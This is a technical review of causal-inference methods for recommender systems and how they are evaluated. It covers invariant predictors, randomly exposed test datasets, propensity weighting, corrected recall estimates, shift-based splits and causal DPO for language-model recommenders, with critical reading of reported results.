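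In the example with t = 1.2, the full predictor has an error of 0.493 and the invariant predictor has an error of 0.5. Distinguishing them takes on the order of 150 responses because the gap is only 0.007. With t = 2 the gap is 0.28, and a few responses should be enough, though the theorem also requires a minimum sample. Choosing the wrong predictor adds little error when the gap is small. Causal knowledge is thus most useful after a large shift, because the choice matters more and takes fewer responses to make.

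A longer list of candidates makes mistakes more likely. In simulations with eight candidates and only four responses, the algorithm did worse than the best invariant predictor for medium-sized shifts, and doubling the responses to eight helped a lot. Better causal knowledge shortens the list, but it may not be available. When Kostin and colleagues analysed real gene-expression data from several experimental settings, the standard test for invariance rejected every set of features, so they had to use all 512 possible sets, which amounts to having no causal knowledge.

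### Causal features on real data

The theory does not establish how often real shifts are large enough, and of the right kind, for causal predictors to perform better. Nastl and Hardt compared predictors on 16 tasks, none involving recommenders, using tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to select a set of features that almost certainly cause the outcome and a larger set of "arguably causal" ones. In the diabetes task, for example, the first set contained four of the 25 features, including education and former smoking. They trained models on some groups, such as certain states or racial groups, and tested them on others.

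In all 16 tasks Nastl and Hardt tested, models using all features were the most accurate on both familiar and new groups, up to statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features were also more accurate than those using only the strictly causal ones. Causal predictors lost at least as much accuracy as the others when moved to a new group. In the eight tasks with enough data to try them, IRM and four other causal training methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt could identify such effects.

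The result is partly due to how little information the causal features contained. In seven tasks, models that used only these features often did little more than predict the most common outcome. Two hospital tasks had 7,491 features, of which only five were classified as causal. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. They also found that misclassifying a single feature couldn't explain the results, except in one task about students' answers.

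Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the comparison didn't test the theory's central condition. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, the relation between feature and outcome changed a lot between groups for many supposedly causal features, but was stable for many non-causal ones. In the income task, for example, it changed for place of birth and race. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified features or left out hidden confounders. This defends the theory but makes it harder to use, because an engineer choosing causal features for a recommender would usually have less research to rely on than Nastl and Hardt did.

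Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the effect of the non-causal features reverses between training and testing. The causal predictor performs better than the alternative after the reversal and worse without it, as in the front-page example. But their formula calculates the outcome directly from the "non-causal" features, so these features are causes whose effect changes. The simulation therefore shows the advantage of stable features over unstable ones, which may differ from the advantage of causes over other features.

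A second reply, *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), attributes the problem to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. For example, people in every country might click less on expensive items, while richer countries have both higher prices and more clicks. In the pooled data, higher prices could then go with more clicks, and a model without income would learn the wrong direction for the effect of price. In a simulation with this structure, ordinary regression and methods such as IRM all got the direction wrong. Adding summaries of each environment, such as the average of the observed feature, corrected it. Adding a proxy for the hidden confounder improved the predictions more.

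This explains how a feature that isn't a cause can make a predictor more robust. A user's phone model may not affect whether they want an expensive item, but it can indicate their income, which does. Reddy and colleagues prove that under such shifts the best predictions require learning relations specific to each environment, not only those that stay constant. In their later slides, *When Shifts Happen*, boosted decision trees reach 69.9% accuracy in new environments with the causal features from Nastl and Hardt's tasks, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. IRM reaches 64.9% with all features. But a standard neural network does slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all of them (73.3%), so adding features doesn't always help.

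## Tests on items shown to users at random

If a service shows items at random, all user-item pairs have the same propensity, so a plain average over the recorded pairs is an unbiased estimate of the average over all pairs, even with hidden confounders. Researchers therefore train recommenders on an ordinary log and test them on responses to randomly shown items (randomly exposed data). This comes close to an experiment, although the people who respond are often volunteers.

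Testing recommenders on a held-back part of the log can be badly misleading. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) trained 123 configurations of standard recommenders on short-video data. They ranked the configurations once on held-out log records and once on a nearly complete table of who watched what. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 (every pair in opposite order) to 1 (every pair in the same order). On the video data, τ was between −0.17 and −0.59 for every test design, so the ordinary test tended to favour the worse recommenders. On film ratings, the agreement was mostly positive but weak, with a maximum τ of 0.43. They suggest several reasons for the difference between the datasets, such as the lack of time order in the video data, but did not test them separately.

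### Four datasets

Coat is the smallest of the four commonly used datasets. Schnabel and colleagues gave 290 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, a simple web shop with 300 coats and asked them to find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 that the researchers picked at random. The random ratings are few and come from people who were pretending to shop.

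Yahoo! R3, the "Music" data in the noise tests above, comes from the internet radio service LaunchCast. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues collected the random ratings for *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) in August and September 2006, from US listeners who clicked on a link in the player. Each listener rated ten songs from one to five. The songs were drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000, and listeners could play a thirty-second clip of each. The test data come from 5,400 of these listeners, who had already rated at least ten songs in normal use.

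The same study gives direct evidence that ratings are missing not at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs listeners had chosen to rate. In a survey, 94% of respondents said they very often rate songs they love, 78% songs they hate and 37% songs they feel neutral about. Listeners don't seem to have applied a harsher standard in the study. Marlin and colleagues found that the two ratings agreed well in the roughly 1,700 cases where a listener had rated the same song in both settings.

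In *KuaiRec*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to record how every user in a group responded to every video in a set, instead of sampling. They selected 1,411 users and 3,327 videos on the Chinese app Kuaishou so that the users had already watched as many of the videos as possible, then inserted the missing videos into these users' feeds over 15 days. The resulting table of users and videos is 99.6% full, and the gaps are videos by authors whom users had blocked. A video counts as liked if the user watched it for more than twice its length.

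This selection favours popular videos, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and probably heavy users too. They compared the 1,411 users with all Kuaishou users on six features, including age and location, and found no significant differences, but none of the features measured how much people watch. A model can also do well on KuaiRec without personalising anything. In the ranking by Parajuli and colleagues, a model that uses only the average for each user and each video, and so puts the videos in the same order for everyone, came third with an NDCG@10 of 0.654, compared with 0.672 for the best model.

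*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes data from the same app, which for about two weeks in spring 2022 sometimes replaced one video in a recommended list with a random one from a pool of 7,583. Users did not know about the replacements. The data cover 27,285 users and 1,186,059 random showings, about 43 per user, with 12 kinds of response such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Of the four datasets, this one has the most natural responses, because people were using the app as usual. However, the researchers dropped anyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, and the pool is tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the same users' ordinary feeds.

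### What weighting gained

In 2016, Schnabel and colleagues reported that inverse propensity weighting cut the mean squared error of matrix factorisation on the randomly selected songs in Yahoo! R3 from 1.891 to 0.989. On Coat, the error fell much less, from 1.202 to 1.093.

Much of the Yahoo! gain probably comes from correcting the general level of the predictions. Listeners prefer to rate songs they like, so a model trained on the log predicts ratings that are too high for most songs. Weighting by star value lowers all the predictions, which reduces the squared error but needn't change the order of the songs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2021) measured both effects in *AutoDebias*. On Yahoo! R3, inverse propensity weighting reduced the logarithmic loss, which penalises wrong probabilities, from 0.587 to 0.448. The AUC, which depends only on the order, fell from 0.727 to 0.723.

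The table compares AUC on random items in that study and two later ones. The 2025 results are from *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*, which uses a neural network instead of matrix factorisation. The 2026 results are from *ConAlign* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who calculated AUC for each user and then averaged it.

| Year and dataset | No correction | Inverse propensity | Doubly robust |
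|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, Coat | 0.747 | 0.759 | 0.765 |
| 2025, Coat | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.768 |
| 2026, Coat | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.684 |
| 2021, Yahoo! R3 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| 2025, Yahoo! R3 | 0.682 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 2026, Yahoo! R3 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| 2025, KuaiRec | 0.835 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| 2026, KuaiRand | 0.562 | 0.542 | 0.466 |

The doubly robust method helps on Coat in all three studies, though the gain of 0.006 in the 2025 study is smaller than the variation of about 0.01 between runs of the same method. On Yahoo! R3 it helps in only one of three studies. On KuaiRand both corrections make results worse, and the doubly robust model ranks videos worse than chance. Very small propensities can cause such failures, which Li and colleagues designed StableDR to prevent, but the cause here may be different.

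Newer variants do somewhat better. The 2025 study compared 21 existing corrections, and the best AUC among them was 0.770 on Coat, 0.704 on Yahoo! R3 and 0.842 on KuaiRec. These scores are 0.007 to 0.022 above the uncorrected network, and part of the gain comes from picking the best of 21 after seeing the results. The study's own method, which models the correlation between the hidden influences on exposure and on response, reached 0.775, 0.715 and 0.854.

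### What Recall@5 measures on ten random songs

AUC compares liked items with disliked ones across the whole catalogue, and random items are enough to estimate it. But users see only the top of the list. To measure performance there, researchers usually rank each user's random items and calculate Recall@5, the share of the liked ones that land in the top five. *Debias Can Be Unreliable* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this number is a poor measure of performance in the top five of the full catalogue.

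Each Yahoo! R3 listener rated ten random songs out of 1,000, so ranking in the top five of those ten corresponds roughly to ranking in the top 500 of the catalogue. In general, the top five of a random sample corresponds roughly to the top 5 × (catalogue size) / (sample size) of the catalogue.

Suppose a listener likes a song that the recommender ranks 100th. About a tenth of the other songs rank above it, so on average about one of the nine other songs in the sample will rank above it. The song makes the sample's top five 99.9% of the time. Moving it up to 5th place could put it on the listener's first screen but would hardly change the measured recall. Even a song ranked 300th makes the top five about 90% of the time.

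Wang and colleagues prove that recall on the sample and recall at the equivalent depth have the same expected value when averaged over all possible rankings of the catalogue. That average describes a recommender that orders items at random, so the theorem alone doesn't show how well one can compare two real recommenders on the sample. They tested this on KuaiRec, where the true recall is known. They trained many versions of one recommender with different settings and correlated Recall@5 on random samples with true recall at various depths. The correlation was above 0.9 for depths over 100 and below 0.6 for depths under 10.

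Gao and colleagues tested eight recommenders that make suggestions over several rounds, four of which also ask about the user's preferences. They used simulated users built from random subsets of the KuaiRec table. When a user had several acceptable videos, the ranking of the eight systems changed as the subset grew from 10% of the table to all of it. Random sampling gives correct averages over user-item pairs, but not necessarily correct values for measures that depend on a whole list of items.

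The corrected estimate of Wang and colleagues uses the same random responses but ranks the whole catalogue:

1. Score every item for the user and sort the items by score.
2. Note the score of the item in position K + 1.
3. Among the random items that the user liked, calculate the share with a higher score than that.
4. Average this share over users.

This works because the liked items in a random sample are a random subset of everything the user likes. If a listener likes 100 songs and 8 of them are in the recommender's top 50, the true Recall@50 is 8%, and each liked song in the sample has an 8% chance of being one of those eight. The proof doesn't cover users who liked nothing in their sample, because the share of their liked items in the top 50 is zero divided by zero. An average that leaves these users out gives too much weight to people who like many songs.

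The estimate is also noisy for short lists. Of the 48,600 ratings in this study's Yahoo! R3 test set, only about 240 can be expected to be for songs that a given recommender ranks in its top five for that listener.

### The re-evaluation

Wang and colleagues then used both schemes to compare matrix factorisation with four other methods, including dynamic negative sampling (DNS) and Chen and colleagues' AutoDebias. DNS trains a model to score liked items above the unrated items that it currently ranks highly. All figures are Recall@5.

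| Method | KuaiRec, full data | KuaiRec, corrected | KuaiRec, usual | Yahoo! R3, corrected | Yahoo! R3, usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.0257 | 0.0267 | 0.4859 | 0.0131 | 0.7085 |
| Inverse propensity | 0.0266 | 0.0273 | 0.4889 | 0.0095 | 0.6572 |
| Doubly robust | 0.0262 | 0.0267 | 0.4849 | 0.0075 | 0.7195 |
| AutoDebias | 0.0317 | 0.0323 | 0.5181 | 0.0550 | 0.8085 |
| DNS | 0.0237 | 0.0245 | 0.5288 | 0.0490 | 0.8330 |

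On KuaiRec, DNS ranks first under the usual scheme but last on the full data. The corrected estimates are within 4% of the true values and in the same order, apart from one tie.

On Yahoo! R3, the usual scheme puts the doubly robust method slightly ahead of matrix factorisation, but its corrected estimate is little more than half as high. Inverse propensity weighting also does worse than matrix factorisation. Five songs picked at random would have a recall of about 0.005, so the doubly robust method and inverse propensity weighting are not far above chance at the top of the list.

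Both corrections improve on matrix factorisation by 2% to 4% in the full KuaiRec data. The training and test records add up to exactly the 4,676,570 records of the full table, so the recommenders apparently trained on about 41% of all user-item pairs. This is an unusual setting for the corrections, because an ordinary log is missing a far larger share of pairs.

### How AutoDebias uses random responses

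AutoDebias starts from a general loss that contains the standard corrections as special cases:

Σ w₁ · error(prediction, recorded response), over recorded pairs
+ Σ w₂ · error(prediction, imputed response), over all pairs.

Inverse propensity weighting sets w₂ to zero and makes w₁ proportional to 1/p̂. The doubly robust method corresponds to another choice of weights. AutoDebias instead learns both sets of weights and the imputed responses from randomly exposed data. Each training round has three steps:

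1. Update the recommender provisionally on the log, using the current weights and imputed responses.
2. Measure the provisional recommender's loss on the random responses, and adjust the weights and imputed responses to reduce it.
3. Go back and update the recommender on the log again, this time with the adjusted values.

AutoDebias therefore trains on random data indirectly. The recommender fits only the logged and imputed responses, while the random data determine how much weight each response gets. Chen and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings to set these weights (2,700 ratings on Yahoo! R3 and 232 on Coat), another 5% to tune settings, and the remaining 90% for testing. That is too few ratings to determine a separate weight for every user-item pair, so w₁ is a product of one factor for the user, one for the item and one for the response.

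Learning only w₁ raised NDCG@5 on Yahoo! R3 from 0.550 to 0.573. Adding imputed responses raised it to 0.581, and also learning w₂ raised it to 0.645. The learned response for unrated songs was −0.913 on a scale from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like), so the full method assumes that listeners would probably dislike the songs they never rated. This is a sensible guess for LaunchCast, where ratings influenced what the station played and listeners mostly rated songs they liked.

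DNS uses the same signal without any random data, by treating unrated songs as negative examples. This may be why it comes close to AutoDebias in the corrected Yahoo! R3 results, far ahead of matrix factorisation and inverse propensity weighting, which learn only from rated songs. If so, the large gap comes more from using missing ratings as evidence than from estimating propensities well.

AutoDebias did less well in the 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues. It beat matrix factorisation on randomly shown items in Yahoo! R3 (0.668 against 0.646) and KuaiRand (0.596 against 0.562), but not in Coat. Training it on Yahoo! R3 took 4,561 seconds, compared with 53 for matrix factorisation. On held-out records from the ordinary log, it did worse than matrix factorisation on all three datasets. This matters to a service that will keep choosing what to show, because its users will mostly see selected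 items.

### Who gets to train on random data

Published scores are hard to compare because researchers give their methods different amounts of random data. The 2025 study in the AUC table used none of it in training, so it estimated propensities by logistic regression. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings to estimate propensities on Yahoo! R3 but none on Coat. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) set aside 5% on Yahoo! R3 and 20% on Coat. Zhang and colleagues trained on half of the random ratings in both datasets.

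Half of the random ratings in Yahoo! R3 amounts to 27,000, or 27 per song. That is enough to estimate roughly, without a causal model, how much listeners in general like each song when they haven't chosen it.

Zhang and colleagues propose ConAlign, which trains one network on the log and a second on random responses. The second network also receives what the first has learned, and an extra term in the loss pulls it towards the first on examples where the first is more accurate. On Yahoo! R3's random songs, ConAlign has an AUC of 0.684, compared with 0.646 for matrix factorisation trained on the log alone. Without the extra term, the AUC is still 0.683, so nearly all of the gain comes from the second network and its random training data. The extra term mainly helps accuracy on the ordinary log, where removing it lowers the AUC from 0.654 to 0.629.

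For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues added the 2,700 random ratings that AutoDebias uses to the training data for plain matrix factorisation. On Yahoo! R3, this raised matrix factorisation's NDCG@5 only from 0.550 to 0.554, while AutoDebias reached 0.645, so access to the ratings doesn't explain AutoDebias's lead. On Coat, AutoDebias's NDCG@5 was 0.522, almost the same as the doubly robust method's 0.521.

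### Later changes, attacks and large catalogues

Like the guarantees for weighting, these tests cover only the same users and items as the log, under much the same conditions, so a recommender that does well on them may still fail when tastes change or the service enters a new country. Coat and Yahoo! R3 have no timestamps, so researchers can't train on earlier ratings and test on later ones. KuaiRand has timestamps, but its random showings span less than three weeks. Zhang and colleagues trained on the first two weeks and tested on the last two days.

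These tests also don't measure resistance to manipulation, because none of the four datasets contains known fake profiles. Researchers could add fake profiles to the training log and use the random responses as a clean test set, but the result would depend on the attacks they chose.

Catalogue size is a harder limit. Coat has 300 items, and KuaiRand's random pool has 7,583 videos. If a recommender ranks only the videos in that pool, about 780 of KuaiRand's 1,186,059 random showings should be of a video in its top five for the user who saw it. If the app had drawn its random videos from all 32 million in the users' ordinary feeds, and the recommender ranked all of them, the expected number would be 0.2. The corrected estimate would still be unbiased in principle, but there would be almost no data to calculate it from.

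## Tests on data split to create a shift

Researchers can use responses to randomly shown items to test whether a recommender has corrected for past selection, but these responses usually come from the same people and period as the training log. To test for other changes, researchers split an existing log so that the training and test records differ in a chosen way. Causal methods tend to perform best on these tests, sometimes by 50% or more. But the gains often have other possible explanations, and some of the methods they are compared with are weak.

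### How researchers build a shift

| What changes | Training records | Test records | What the split imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feature | Before the feature changes | After it changes | A pay rise |
| Place | A user's reviews in one state | The same user's reviews in another | A house move |
| Time | Earlier | Later | Normal use of a trained recommender |
| Popularity | A few items very common, most rare | All items about equally common | Choices unaffected by fashion |
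| Exposure | Items the service chose to show | Nearly all items | A service that no longer selects |

The time split comes closest to what a working recommender faces, but only if every test record is later than every training record. Zhang, Feng and colleagues ensure this by dividing each log into ten periods of equal length and testing on the last. Two of the studies below instead hold out the latest 20% of each user's interactions. Someone who left the service in 2015 then has test records from 2015, while other users' training records may run to 2018. The recommender can learn from those later records which items were about to become popular in 2015.

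The popularity split is more artificial, because people on a real service never choose all items equally often. Any method that ranks rare items higher has an advantage in such a test. DICE, which learns separate vectors for a user's interests and for their tendency to follow the crowd, was tested on data of this kind. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran DICE on their time split, its Recall@20 was slightly below that of ordinary matrix factorisation on all three datasets.

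The nearly complete KuaiRec table makes a good test set for shifts in exposure. Without such a table, some researchers fill in the missing test ratings with predictions from matrix factorisation, so a high score partly reflects how closely a model matches another recommender.

He, Wang and colleagues (2022) complained that there was no unified method for different kinds of shift. Newer methods are meant to handle several kinds, but their tests mostly apply only one to each dataset. When a method does well, it is therefore hard to tell whether it suits the shift or the dataset.

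### When a user's circumstances change

When someone's life changes, usually only some of their tastes change. *Disentangled Interest Network for Out-of-Distribution CTR Prediction* (2026) builds its causal model for predicting click-through rates on this idea. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman who bought red high heels before she became pregnant. A good recommender would stop suggesting high heels but still use her preference for red.

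Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, turn this into a method called COR. Its graph separates the preferences that depend on recorded user features, such as age and income, from those that don't:

```
recorded features, hidden features  →  feature-dependent preferences
hidden features                     →  other preferences
both kinds of preference            →  interactions
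```

Income might affect how much a user cares about price, for example. Hidden features include a tendency to conform and the user's social network.

COR learns the graph's equations with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder guesses a user's hidden features from their history and recorded features. The decoder then follows the arrows of the graph to reproduce the history. Training maximises

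E[ log P(history | recorded, hidden) ] − β · KL( guessed hidden features, standard normal ),

where the expectation is over the encoder's guesses. The second term is a penalty that grows as the guesses depart from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose a user's income rises, but their history is full of cheap copies of branded goods. COR treats the rise as an intervention on income and makes its prediction in three steps:

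1. Give the encoder the old history and the new income, and use the resulting hidden features to calculate the preferences that don't depend on income.
2. Give the encoder an empty history and the new income, and use the result to calculate the income-dependent preferences.
3. Combine the two kinds of preference to score every item.

The old purchases therefore affect only the preferences that don't depend on income. Because the income-dependent preferences are estimated from an empty history, everyone with the same recorded features gets the same estimate, apart from random variation. A user who cared unusually little about price before their income rose gets the same estimate as anyone else with those features and the new income. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that keeping the most recent interactions might improve this step.

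Step 1 is also questionable because it combines the new income with purchases made on the old income. The encoder may represent a high income and cheap purchases as a hidden love of bargains, which affects the preferences that the method keeps. Standard counterfactual reasoning would infer the hidden features from the old income.

The graph also has no arrow from recorded to hidden features, so it leaves out the possibility that a pay rise changes whom the user spends time with. The service has to know that the income changed, and COR does not cover changes in hidden features, such as mood.

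Wang, Lin and colleagues tested COR on three datasets:

- The synthetic data has 1,000 users and 1,000 items. Average income is −1 in training and +1 in the test, on a scale where incomes have a standard deviation of 1.
- The Meituan food data has 11,400 purchases from weekdays, the original setting, and 6,944 from weekends, the shifted one. The changed feature is the user's average spending level.
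- The Yelp data covers 7,975 users who moved to another state, with 305,128 interactions before the move and 99,525 after it.

The researchers held back some records from before each change for an ordinary test. The table shows Recall@20 for the synthetic data and Recall@50 for the other two datasets. The factorisation machine uses recorded user features, while MultiVAE uses only the interaction history.

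| Method | Synthetic, before | Synthetic, after | Meituan, before | Meituan, after | Yelp, before | Yelp, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation machine | 0.367 | 0.107 | 0.085 | 0.012 | 0.123 | 0.096 |
| MultiVAE | 0.369 | 0.041 | 0.105 | 0.024 | 0.140 | 0.037 |
| COR | 0.363 | 0.144 | 0.116 | 0.037 | 0.154 | 0.142 |

After the shift, COR beats the best of its five competitors by 34%, 55% and 47%. The researchers chose all settings on unshifted data, so COR was not tuned to the new conditions.

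The synthetic data also shows that the method can work as intended. After the incomes of 477 low-income users rose sharply, 77% of the items they liked were expensive. Expensive items made up 81% of COR's recommendations to them, 47% of the factorisation machine's, and 12% of those from MacridVAE, another method that uses only the history.

But on this dataset, the researchers gave COR a finer graph showing which preferences income affects. They knew this because they had generated the data. Without that graph, COR's Recall@20 was 0.111, barely above the factorisation machine's 0.107. With the finer graph but without discounting the old history, it was only 0.076.

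On Yelp, discounting the old history raises COR's recall only from 0.138 to 0.142, so most of its lead there must come from other parts of the model. People who move from Florida to Michigan will mostly eat in Michigan, so a recommender can gain a lot just by learning which restaurants are in which state. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary recommender that leaves out restaurants in the old state.

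The Meituan result is based on very little data. The test set is a tenth of the weekend purchases, or about 694. If each purchase counts equally, COR found about 26 of them and the best competitor about 17, so the 55% gain is a difference of about nine purchases. Spending level is also a doubtful cause, because it summarises what people buy.

COR's advantage may not last long after a change. When the researchers retrained all the models on up to 30% of the new records, the differences between methods gradually shrank. COR is therefore most useful when a service knows about a user's new circumstances but has seen little of their new behaviour.

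### When popularity changes

A change in popularity affects all users at once. Zhang, Feng and colleagues handle it with backdoor adjustment, which deletes the arrow from popularity to exposure. The result is a weighted sum of an item's click rates at different levels of popularity. Each level is weighted by how common it is in general, rather than by how common it was when the old recommender showed the item.

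Suppose users click on item A in 30% of showings when it is popular and 10% when it is not. If it was popular during 90% of its showings, its click rate in the log is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.28. If items overall are popular 20% of the time, the adjusted click rate is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14.

The adjustment can also change the ranking. Suppose item B suits these users better, with click rates of 36% when it is popular and 12% when it is not. However, it was popular during only 10% of its showings. Its click rate in the log is 0.144, about half of A's. Its adjusted click rate is 0.168, which puts it ahead of A.

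Zhang, Feng and colleagues avoid calculating the sum by assuming that the click probability is proportional to

match(user, item) × popularity^γ.

Popularity is the item's share of all interactions in the current period, and γ sets how strongly it influences users. Averaging over popularity multiplies every match score by the same constant, so ranking by the match score alone gives the adjusted order. This assumes that popularity has the same proportional effect on all users, whether they follow trends or avoid them.

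The method also needs each item's popularity to vary over time. Results were far worse when the researchers used one overall popularity value per item. The model then has little way of distinguishing a good match from a popular item.

Removing popularity from the ranking discards useful information, however. If A will be popular next week and B will not, the expected click rates are 0.30 for A and 0.12 for B, so a service that wants clicks should show A first. Zhang, Feng and colleagues add that some items are popular because they are good or match a current trend. They therefore remove the effect of past popularity in training and multiply the match score by forecast popularity when making recommendations. The forecast is

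last period's share + α · (last period's share − previous period's share).

The table shows Recall@20 on the last period of each dataset.

| Method | Kwai | Douban | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last period's most popular items, for everyone | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.055 |
| Matrix factorisation × forecast popularity | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Adjusted match only | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
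| Adjusted match × forecast popularity | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.140 |

Matrix factorisation is a weak baseline here. On two of the three datasets, it does worse than showing everyone the same recently popular items. Multiplying its scores by forecast popularity also helps more than the causal adjustment alone. The fairest test of the adjustment compares the two methods that use the forecast. In that comparison, the adjustment raises recall by 43% on Kwai, 16% on Douban and 30% on Tencent. These gains are substantial, but much smaller than those over plain matrix factorisation.

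The researchers chose the settings, including γ, using 30% of users in the last period and tested on the other 70%. A real service couldn't do this, because it would need clicks from the period it is trying to predict. The other methods had the same advantage, so it affects the size of the scores more than the comparison between methods. The test also leaves out new users and new items.

The same adjustment works for other recorded confounders. *Addressing Confounding Feature Issue for Causal Recommendation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to video length, since people are more likely to finish short videos even if they don't like them. Creators choose length and content together, so the content reveals the length, and leaving length out of the model doesn't solve the problem. The paper's model instead predicts the response at every length and weights each prediction by how common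 that length is in the log. Because it doesn't assume that length has the same proportional effect on everyone, it has to calculate the sum of these weighted predictions. To save time, it calculates the match between user and content once and passes it to a small network for each length.

### Graph recommenders and worst-case training

Popularity and video length are in the log, but many confounders are not. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people bought more masks and more fitness equipment, and a recommender could wrongly conclude that buyers of masks like to exercise. Zhao, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representation Learning via Causal Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, try to remove such effects from recommenders that pass information along the network of users and items. Their method, CausalDiffRec, works as follows:

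1. It makes several copies of the network and adds or deletes links so that the copies differ widely.
2. It compresses each copy into short vectors and infers an environment variable from them.
3. It adds noise to the vectors in small steps and trains a neural network, which also receives the environment variable, to remove the noise. This is a diffusion model, the kind of model often used to generate images.
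4. It uses the cleaned vectors to rank items with LightGCN.

The method is meant to perform a backdoor adjustment that averages over environments instead of levels of popularity. But it creates these environments by editing one log, and nothing ensures that the edits resemble a pandemic or any other real change.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a rival approach that needs no causal graph. It chooses the recommender f with the lowest loss under the worst distribution Q within a set distance of the training distribution:

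minimise over f, maximise over nearby Q: E[ error of f under Q ].

Suppose one recommender has an error of 0.2 for a group that makes up 80% of users and 0.6 for everyone else, while another has errors of 0.3 and 0.4. The first has the lower average error in training, 0.28 against 0.32. If the smaller group could grow to half of all users, their worst-case average errors are 0.40 and 0.35, so distributionally robust optimization (DRO) selects the second. DRO protects against any shift within a chosen distance of the training distribution, but it can be too cautious because some of those shifts would never happen. A causal model can handle larger shifts if its graph is right, because the graph specifies what stays fixed.

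Zhao, Lan and colleagues compared CausalDiffRec with ten other methods. The table shows Recall@20 for some of them. SimGCL adds random noise to the vectors during training, and DR-GNN applies DRO to a graph recommender. InvPref and InvCF are designed to learn invariant preferences.

| Method | Food (time) | KuaiRec (exposure) | Yelp2018 (popularity) | Douban (popularity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.040 | 0.112 | 0.0035 | 0.0049 |
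| SimGCL | 0.041 | 0.120 | 0.0106 | 0.0167 |
| InvPref | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.0108 | 0.0093 |
| InvCF | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.0013 | 0.0033 |
| DR-GNN | 0.044 | 0.127 | 0.0076 | 0.0038 |
| CausalDiffRec | 0.046 | 0.163 | 0.0120 | 0.0197 |

CausalDiffRec beats DR-GNN on all four datasets, but by only 6% on Food. SimGCL, which has no causal model, comes fairly close to CausalDiffRec under both popularity shifts. Success on one split is also a poor predictor of success on another. InvPref is the best of the older methods on Yelp2018 but scores less than half as much as LightGCN on KuaiRec. InvCF was designed for popularity shifts, yet it does worse than LightGCN on both popularity splits.

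CausalDiffRec may be a better recommender overall rather than a more robust one. On Yelp2018, Zhao, Lan and colleagues also report Recall@10 for a test without a shift. CausalDiffRec scores more than four times as high as LightGCN in both tests. Its score is 34% lower in the shifted test than in the unshifted one, compared with 36% lower for DR-GNN and 39% lower for LightGCN. The researchers attribute CausalDiffRec's lead in the unshifted test to extra training data and additional information about users and items, which could also explain much of its lead after the shift.

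Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. On Food, CausalDiffRec's Recall@20 is 0.046 in the main comparison but 0.041 in the test of its components, and the second figure is lower than DR-GNN's 0.044. The paper also reports that CausalDiffRec improves Recall@10 on Food by 5.6% over the next best method, but in its table InvCF scores 0.038 and CausalDiffRec 0.028.

### Language models as recommenders

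Some recommenders give a large language model a list of items that a user has chosen and ask it to name the next one. Researchers often train these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of one chosen and one rejected item. For a user's history x and an item y, let

r(y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the model under training and π₀ is a fixed copy from before this training. With σ as the logistic function, DPO minimises

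−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen item more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that DPO also strengthens the model's preference for any feature that is more common among chosen items, whether or not it reflects taste. Popularity is one such feature if researchers pick the rejected items at random, because chosen items are then more popular on average. After DPO training, their model recommended the most popular items more often and the least popular ones less often.

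Their method, CausalDPO, adds a penalty to the DPO loss. For each batch of training examples, it groups the model's internal representations into clusters and treats each cluster as an environment. Examples can belong partly to several clusters. The loss is then

DPO loss + λ · Σ MMD(outputs in cluster m, outputs in cluster m′).

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ. The penalty therefore pushes the model to behave similarly in every cluster.

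The environments are inferred from the same data that trains the recommender, so the impossibility result for unlabelled environments applies. Clusters may reflect the season or an item's popularity, but they may also separate horror fans from romance fans, in which case the penalty would suppress a real difference in taste. Zhao, Yang and colleagues prove that the model becomes invariant across the inferred clusters as the penalty approaches zero, but this doesn't guarantee invariance across the real environments. Their error bound also contains a term for the difference between the training and test environments, which training can't reduce.

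Plots of the model's representations give some evidence that the clusters are meaningful. The clusters correspond roughly to item popularity on Yelp2018 and to time periods on MovieLens-10M, the two changes built into those tests. They could also reflect taste.

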